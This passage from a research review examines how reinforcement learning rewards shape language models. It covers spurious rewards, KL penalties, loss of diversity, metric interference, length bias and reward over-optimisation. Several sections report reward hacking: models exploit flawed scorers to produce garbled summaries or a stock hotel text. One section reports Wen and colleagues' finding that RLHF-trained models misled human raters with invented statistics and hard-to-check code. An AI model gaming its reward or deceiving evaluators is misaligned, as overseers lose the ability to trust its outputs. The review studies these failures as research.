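| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's commonest answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The starting model's commonest answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of all responses) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct answers. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. On Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, the random and false rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it, and OLMo 2 gained substantially only from correct answers. If the reward were the source of the improvement, the results should not depend so much on the model.

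Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model could not run it and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Under the random reward, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

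Shao and colleagues then produced the habit without any training, by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about 70% of the random reward's gain. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because when they rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped working but the reward for wrong answers still gave its full gain on MATH-500.

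A random reward should have no effect on average, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the rule that limits how far a batch of samples can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.90 can fall only to 0.72, but nothing stops it from rising, because its upper limit of 1.08 is higher than any probability can be. A token at 0.01 is limited in both directions, to between 0.008 and 0.012. Random increases and decreases therefore no longer cancel out for the likely token, and the model drifts towards what it already does most often. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the random reward gave no reliable improvement, though scores in single runs rose or fell by chance.

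Later work disputes what the drift brings out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the rewards trigger memorised answers, and identifies the layers of the network where it argues this happens. However, its method assumes part of this conclusion, because it classes a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

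Shao and colleagues' own results make memorisation plausible. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, training with the random reward raised scores by 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers raised them by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

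*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) favours a purely statistical account, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It adds that a model can become very sure of a poor solution, so lower entropy doesn't guarantee better answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a more basic objection to claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning. They say the trained model should at least beat the starting model prompted with a few worked examples, which is easy to try. This comparison matters because Shao and colleagues found that the starting model's score was very sensitive to the prompt, and even meaningless placeholder text could raise it a lot.

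All these accounts attribute the gain to the starting model, but they differ on whether the gain would transfer. It should carry over to new problems if it comes from a better habit, but not if the model is remembering answers from a leaked test. Shao and colleagues warn in their abstract, revised in February 2026, that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

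### Why the text usually stays fluent

If training mainly reweights what the model already writes, it should also preserve grammar and readable style, which the model learned from far more text than reinforcement learning ever shows it. The KL penalty strengthens this tendency. For a reward $r(w)$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the distribution with the highest average penalised reward is

$$p^*(w)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)\,e^{r(w)/\beta}$$

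where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities and never replaces them. Take $\beta=0.1$ and a reward between 0 and 1. A text that scores 0.2 higher than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to it. A garbled text that starts out a million times less likely than a fluent one would need a lead of 1.38 just to draw level, which is more than the whole range of the reward. With $\beta=0.01$, a lead of 0.14 would be enough.

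In the formula, a constant reward multiplies every text's probability by the same number, and $Z$ cancels that number, leaving the starting model unchanged. Any improvement under such a reward must therefore come from where the algorithm departs from the formula, as in the sampling noise and clipping described above.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark of seven tasks. Each has task metrics, which measure how well the text meets the task's goal, and separate naturalness metrics, which measure how fluent it is. In one task, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The naturalness metric was perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text high probability.

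| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with the KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Without the penalty, sentiment rose three times as much and perplexity rose six times as much. GPT-2 also computed the perplexity, so the comparison is not fully independent. A model that stays close to GPT-2 will score well almost by definition. Supervised training on human reviews scored worse than PPO with the penalty, which would be strange if perplexity measured how natural the writing is, but is expected if it measures distance from GPT-2.

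Staying close to the starting model helps only if that model can do the task. In CommonGen, another task in the benchmark, the model receives a set of concepts and must write a sensible sentence that uses them all. Ramamurthy and colleagues used T5, a Google model with 220 million parameters, which did very badly without training on the task. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, it learned to repeat parts of its input. Copying easily earns reward because the reference sentences contain the same concepts and most of the rewards count shared words. The penalty made the results worse by keeping the model's output closer to the nonsense it originally produced.

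Supervised training before reinforcement learning reduced the problem. It gave the model better sentences to choose from, and the penalty then kept the model close to a better starting point. The same pattern held in the task of turning tables into text, where the model was also very weak before training on the task. In film reviews and summarisation, where the model could already do something useful before such training, reinforcement learning alone tended to beat supervised training alone.

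Human ratings mostly agreed with the automatic metrics. On all five tasks that people judged, the metrics favoured supervised training followed by PPO over supervised training alone, but people preferred supervised training alone on two of them. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed reward hacking that the metrics missed, which would mean that a text can stay fluent while becoming worse at its task.

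### Loss of diversity

A model that becomes surer of its favourite texts should give more similar answers when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Diversity is thus a held-out metric that this view expects to fall. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured it on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared models after supervised training with the same models after further reinforcement learning against a reward model. From each model they sampled 16 summaries per post and measured how much the summaries differed in wording and in meaning. They then took one summary each of many different posts and measured the same things. These are the scores for OPT, an open model from Meta, with 6.7 billion parameters:

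| What the measure compares | Supervised | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, summaries of different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, summaries of different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The trained model wrote almost the same summary each time it saw the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, lost both kinds of diversity. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference on general instructions, though they doubt that their measures suit such long answers.

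BLEU, CIDEr and the other metrics in the translation and captioning experiments score one text per input, so they could all stay the same or even rise despite a drop from 0.79 to 0.07. The drop fits the view that the starting model supplies the gain, but it doesn't rule out the other views, because a model that had learned to write the single best summary of each post would also write the same summary each time.

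When Kirk and colleagues tried four KL penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1.0 on a LLaMA model, stronger penalties gave less diverse summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones. Under the formula above, a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, so training evidently doesn't always reach the distribution that the formula describes.

More recent research looks at when the loss of variety happens and what accompanies it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on variety in the model's next-token predictions and variety in the finished texts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss in training on checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, as a problem of training for too long. *What Is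 Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examines a related loss, in which prompts become less able to steer a model towards different perspectives.

### What an informative reward adds

The strong version of the view, that the reward hardly matters, holds only in a few favourable cases. In the BLEUBERI experiments, a random reward did little for the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. Both were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the same family that showed no clear gain from the random reward in mathematics. The results therefore agree across open-ended writing and problems with exact answers.

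Different informative rewards can also move the same starting model's score on a measure in opposite directions. In the MT-R1-Zero translation runs, the larger model's BLEU rose when the reward was BLEU and fell when it was COMETKiwi. Both runs started from the same model, so the starting model alone can't explain the difference.

A weaker version fits the evidence better: the starting model supplies the candidates, and the reward selects among them. This differs from simple sharpening, which strengthens the model's most common habit. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its mathematics answers, but only 39.9% of those answers were correct, against 61.5% of the others. Strengthening that habit would therefore do harm, and prompting the model to use Python did cut its accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%. Yet Shao and colleagues found that training with rewards related to the answers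 led it to stop writing code, and this switch accounted for 93.9% of its average gain of 30.6 points. The model already used the better method in about one answer in thirteen, but it needed a reward that distinguished between the two methods.

Kirk and colleagues tested more directly how much selection alone can do, and found that in summarisation it was enough to match the whole gain from training. They left the supervised model unchanged, sampled 16 summaries from it for each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 preferred these summaries to those produced by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, both on Reddit posts and on news articles.

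On general instructions, the order reversed, and reinforcement learning beat the best of 16 samples on all three test sets. Training may have taught the model to produce good answers that were too rare to appear in 16 samples, or to combine skills in a way the starting model never did. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate which explanation is correct.

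## The view that the gain is a scoring artefact

Two metrics can rise together because they share a flaw. Suppose a reward model and a judge both give longer answers higher scores. Training against the reward model then makes answers longer and raises the judge's scores too, even though the extra length is only padding. If much apparent transfer arises this way, agreement between metrics is weak evidence that the text has improved.

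The earlier formula for a metric's score can express this if part of each metric's error is common to several metrics:

$$m_i(w)=a_i\,q(w)+b_i\,s(w)+u_i(w)$$

The new term $s(w)$ is the shared flaw, which might be length. The coefficient $b_i$ is how strongly metric $i$ responds to that flaw, and $u_i(w)$ is the remaining error. If $b_i$ is positive for both the training reward and the held-out metric, training can raise both through $s$ while the quality $q$ stays the same or falls. The two scores can't show whether the gain came from $s$ or $q$. Finding out takes a measure that doesn't respond to $s$, such as a check of whether an answer is correct, or a reader with enough time to notice the padding.

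### BLEU, ROUGE and human readers

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) found in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that reinforcement learning raised BLEU but not human ratings. They trained eight English-to-French models to imitate human translations, then trained each one further with sentence-level BLEU as the reward. Average BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92. Combining the eight models gave 40.35 before reinforcement learning and 41.16 after it, the best result published at the time. Raters fluent in both languages then scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, against 4.82 for human translations.

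Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample might be too small, that the gain in BLEU might be too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match quality as people perceive it. They couldn't tell which, but they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data. The difference of 0.02 in human ratings is evidence only that readers didn't notice the gain in BLEU, not that reinforcement learning did harm.

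A year later, Paulus and colleagues (2017) found clear harm in a study of news summaries, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, which used ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
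| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both at once | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were not part of the reward, but both rose under reinforcement learning. Anyone who looked only at the first three columns would have reported transfer, but readability fell by more than a third. One summary, of an article about a motor race, ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. None of the three ROUGE scores measures grammar, so adding a stray fragment can raise the score on balance if it contains a word likely to be in the reference summary.

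Training on both the reward and imitation gave the best ratings, with smaller gains in ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Part of the ROUGE gain came from fragments, but the rest accompanied better summaries, so the gain wasn't wholly an artefact.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly argues that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation metric probably amplifies its weaknesses. Human raters found the summaries more relevant when the reward was a learned mix of metrics that gave ROUGE-L less weight.

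### Metric interference

Researchers now usually evaluate with a different metric from the one they trained on, but this protects against scoring artefacts only if the two metrics make different errors. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as the use of the same or related metrics both to develop a system and to evaluate it. The output then depends on the metric, so the score partly reflects the metric's own influence on the output. Interference is direct if the metric picks the final output from several candidates, and indirect if it shapes the model's parameters, as a training reward does.

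Their experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, but they isolate the scoring problem well. In the first, they trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and each of the others got the examples that one learned metric scored highest. For English into Chinese, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and Google's MetricX each gave their best score to the model trained on their own selection. Filtering still beat random sampling on most metrics. COMETKiwi's selection improved all nine metrics and raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. The gain from filtering was probably real, but the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

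The second experiment left the model unchanged. TOWER-V2-7B, a translation model, generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence. A metric then scored each candidate using the others as references, and the system output the best-scoring one (minimum Bayes risk decoding). The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. chrF counts matching character sequences, and lower is better for MetricX. These are the results for English into Chinese.

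| Candidate chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised scores on two other learned metrics but lowered BLEU by more than four points. The larger model in the MT-R1-Zero experiments showed the same pattern after reinforcement learning with COMETKiwi as the reward. COMETKiwi and xCOMET have similar designs and training data, so the model's gain on xCOMET is weaker evidence of a common quality than it first appears.

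The table doesn't show whether the learned metrics or the word-overlap metrics were right, since a freer translation could also score lower on BLEU. At a 2024 translation competition, a TOWER-V2 system that chose its outputs by COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not on human ratings. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times its size, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When they instead chose outputs by COMET, that share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET's relation to human scores shifted in the same way. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less.

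Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given if nobody had used it for selection. A statistical model learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET didn't help to choose. Its prediction for the affected system then replaces the real COMET score. The researchers tested this on the competition data with a measure that gives credit for ranking pairs of systems in the same order as people do, and with similar confidence.

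| Metric | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (used for selection) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction barely helped. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from many systems did better, at 0.866 on all pairs. More importantly, COMET, the compromised metric, agreed with human judgements at least as well as the supposedly independent metrics did. Switching to a related metric gained nothing. Switching to chrF, which shares few of COMET's errors, was much worse because chrF is a poor metric to begin with, and a useful check has to be accurate as well as different.

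*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a more cautious design. It uses one metric only to select translations and evaluates them with five others, including BLEU and two from outside the COMET family. It also includes human ratings for English-to-Japanese translation.

### Length as a shared bias

Outside translation, the best-documented shared flaw is a preference for long answers. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 rated the 710-word answers highly, but people marked them down. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models against reward models trained on three kinds of data: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and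 machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD).

They sorted the answers written before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide, compared average rewards within each group, and combined the differences. This gives the gain in reward that remains among answers of similar length. They then discarded the reward model altogether and trained on length alone:

$$r(w)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(w)}{L}-1\right|$$

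They set the target $L$ to 156 tokens for WebGPT, so an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 117 earns 0.75, whatever words it contains. As a control, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. A panel of language models prompted to act as raters compared each result with the starting model's answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
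| Tokens, reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tokens, length reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The strongest single result for the artefact view is that a reward that ignores content did as well with the held-out judges as one learned from preferences. The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because very few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

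Still, length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the length-trained model's answers were shorter than the longest of eight sampled answers but won more often. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD got longer, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. They suggest that the penalty stops the model from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it has to become more descriptive. If so, part of the gain came from the starting model, which could already write fuller answers.

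In the three sets of preferences, the longer answer won only 56%, 60% and 63% of the time, but among eight answers to one prompt, the reward models' scores had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that the reward model had learned little except length. Balancing worked on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, averaging 148 tokens, and the judges preferred its answers to the standard model's in 57% of pairs. A reward can therefore improve judged quality without using length.

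Evaluators have since begun to correct for length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one common method, which estimates how much length contributes to a judge's choices and removes that part from the win rate. The adjusted rates match the rankings from Chatbot Arena's users more closely.

More recent scorers also differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language-model judges on padded answers. Three gave the padded version higher scores, Claude gave it slightly lower ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over a wrong one. An older model, DeBERTa, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, the figures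 were 56.2% and 81.2%. Padding can't raise the scores from two scorers with opposite length biases, so a gain on both is better evidence that the text has improved than a gain on two with the same bias.

Correcting for length in the reward may replace one bias with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and penalised it for every token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change in either case, so an evaluation that used only those would have missed the damage.

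### How learned scorers acquire flaws

A reward model can pass every ordinary test and still reward bad outputs during training. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways this happens and demonstrate each with Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. The generator is given the first part of a grid and must complete it. Its reward comes from a classifier trained on valid and invalid grids.

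The first cause is systematic mislabelling, which can do harm even when only one label in 2,000 is wrong. Pang and colleagues labelled 500 invalid grids as valid in a training set of a million. These were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids but accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

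A coincidence in the training data can have the same effect, even without any wrong labels. In the second case, nearly every invalid training grid repeated a number among its last nine cells. The classifier learned to look for these repeats and scored 99.9% on its test. The generator then learned to avoid them, but 92.8% of its repeat-free grids were still invalid. The same thing happened with real data in a Chinese-to-English translation system. Expert annotators had marked the errors in translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") fell in passages without errors. A reward model trained on these marks rated ellipses highly, and over three quarters of the translations soon contained one. BLEU, which had been 23.1, never got above 21.0. In another run the favoured word was "conduct", and the system wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

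The third cause is a gap in the training data. One classifier was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 ending in another number. Similarly, a summariser was trained with a reward model that checked whether summaries were faithful to their articles. The reward model's training data included no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the summariser's outputs shrank to one or two tokens.

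These causes give some indication of when two scorers will share a flaw. Mislabelled or missing examples affect every model trained on the same data. By contrast, the choice between "conduct" and an ellipsis varied from one training run to the next, and even a metric as crude as BLEU detected the damage from the ellipses.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found both patterns among metrics in use. They applied minimum risk training to translation systems, using one metric at a time. In English-to-German translation, training on COMET raised COMET scores by 13% and scores on UniTE, another learned metric, by 10% to 11%, while BLEU fell by 15%. COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained language model, XLM-RoBERTa, and metrics that shared a base model tended to move together.

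Using BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, as the reward went far worse. BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU dropped to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced one of two nearly identical German texts praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. This text scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was "123". Yan and colleagues trace the text to the many hotel reviews in the translation training data. The collapse showed in every other metric, including BERTScore, which shares a pretrained base with BLEURT and fell below zero. A shared base can therefore inflate a second metric's score without hiding a complete failure. Artefacts like length are harder to catch because the text remains fluent and on topic.

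### Human approval without correctness

People have shared flaws too, which matters because human ratings are the usual way to settle such questions and reward models learn from people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can raise human approval without making answers more correct. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program.

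For the questions, the researchers ran PPO against two reward models, one trained on ratings of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people check programs with a couple of simple tests. The 35 raters for the questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced the output.

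| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

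Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model was trained, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result.

The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was plainly irrelevant. After training, the programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test suite. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test a rater tried.

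When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, correctness rose and wrong answers misled raters far less often. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning as such, were therefore responsible for the misleading answers. The raters had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which is too little time to read it carefully, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The correct answers came from people without a time limit. The experiment is therefore evidence against hurried approval, the kind found in most preference data, and much weaker evidence against careful reading.

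### When a falling metric is the misleading one

A fall in a held-out metric can be an artefact too. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT as the reward to train four systems that translate into English. Their method, which is related to reinforcement learning, takes ten candidate translations and raises the model's score for the best one relative to the worst. For three of the languages, crowd workers compared 50 of the trained system's translations with the starting model's, using the reference as a guide. The last two columns give the share of translations that a majority of workers found better and the share that a majority found worse. Most of the rest were ties.

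| Source language | BLEU, before and after | BLEURT, before and after | Adequacy (better / worse) | Coverage (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 21% / 19% | 23% / 12% |
| Russian | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 26% / 19% | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 26% / 29% | 22% / 20% |
| Romanian | 34.11 → 34.17 | 0.069 → 0.077 | not tested | not tested |

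Adequacy is how well a translation conveys the meaning, and coverage is how much of the meaning it keeps. In Japanese, BLEU fell by 28%, but the workers saw about as many improvements as losses. Across the three languages, adequacy was better in 24% of cases and worse in 22%, coverage was better in 23% and worse in 17%, and fluency was better about as often as it was worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves coverage and, less evenly, adequacy, but 50 sentences per language is a small sample even for that conclusion. Systems they trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did at least as well against the starting model, with adequacy better in 26% of cases and worse in 16%. The study shows that BLEU can fall sharply without readers judging the translations worse overall, but it doesn't establish that BLEURT is the better reward.

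Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. The better ones were often closer in meaning to the reference. Because the sample was chosen from cases that BLEURT favoured, these proportions are weak evidence about the output as a whole.

The hotel text came from training on a later version of the same metric. The direction of translation seems to matter. Yan and colleagues saw the collapse when translating from English into German and Chinese, whereas in all three directions into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE. But Pang and colleagues found that even German-to-English translations became repetitive for very long sentences as BLEURT rose. BLEU fell for both the Japanese system and the one that wrote about hotels, but anyone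 who read ten of the hotel system's translations would have noticed its failure.

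## The view that transfer and over-optimisation are stages of one process

Most studies of transfer compare a model before training with the same model at one later point. They can't show what happened in between, or what would have happened if training had gone on. If transfer and over-optimisation are stages of one process, a team that stopped early would find that other measures rose along with the reward, while a team that trained the same model on the same reward for longer would find that they fell.

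On this view, designers pick or train a reward because it tracks quality on ordinary text, so as long as the model writes ordinary text, most changes that raise its score are real improvements. For example, a summariser stops leaving out the main point, or a translator stops dropping clauses. The same training continues after these improvements run out, but more and more of the changes that still raise the score exploit flaws in the reward and make the text worse.

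This view would explain some results that otherwise look contradictory. COMETKiwi training raised BLEU in the weaker of the two MT-R1-Zero translation models and lowered it in the stronger one, which had fewer easy improvements left. Singhal and colleagues' length-trained models won fewer comparisons once the KL penalty no longer kept them near their starting point. Neither result traces the whole curve, which would require measuring the target quality in a series of models trained under steadily increasing optimisation pressure.

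### Both stages in one summariser

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported both stages in a single OpenAI project. The researchers started with models trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. Paid raters read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. The researchers trained a reward model on about 64,000 of these choices, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the summariser against it.

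Raters preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' own in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, and raters preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

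Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The reward model was trained only on choices of which summary was better overall, but the models trained with its reward beat the supervised ones on all four scales, most clearly on coverage. The larger model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the users' summaries. The same workforce had supplied the training preferences, so these scores are closely related to the reward.

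News articles were a harder test because the summariser had trained only on Reddit posts, more than half of them about relationships. The models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
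| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Reinforcement learning on Reddit posts brought the model close to one trained on news. Raters clearly liked longer summaries, since they scored an article's first three sentences above everything else in the table. For the two Reddit models, an extra 100 characters was associated with a quality score 0.4 to 0.9 points higher, so the reinforcement-learning model's extra 48 characters would explain at most about half of its 0.84-point gain.

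ROUGE, which was not used in the training, fell slightly on Reddit posts, where people preferred the trained model, and rose on news. When both summaries in a pair came from the model before reinforcement learning, ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs. When both came from the trained model, it agreed on about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed on 62%. A metric that is a usable check on a model's text before reinforcement learning can therefore become useless afterwards.

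The second stage appeared when Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted ever higher approval while the raters' actual approval fell. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. A heavily optimised model summarised it as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by question marks and swearing. Its summaries of quite different posts used much the same phrases, but still gave a rough idea of each post's content.

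The same happened with ROUGE as the target. The researchers used best-of-n sampling, the method Kirk and colleagues used to choose the best of 16 summaries, with n as high as 2,048. Choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but approval peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. These results come from separate runs and different values of n, so the stages here are amounts of optimisation, which may not correspond to stages in time within one run.

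### Formulas for the rise and fall

Tracing such curves with human raters is expensive because every point needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a gold scorer, a stronger scorer that represents the target quality and that nobody trains against. Their gold scorer, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

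In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

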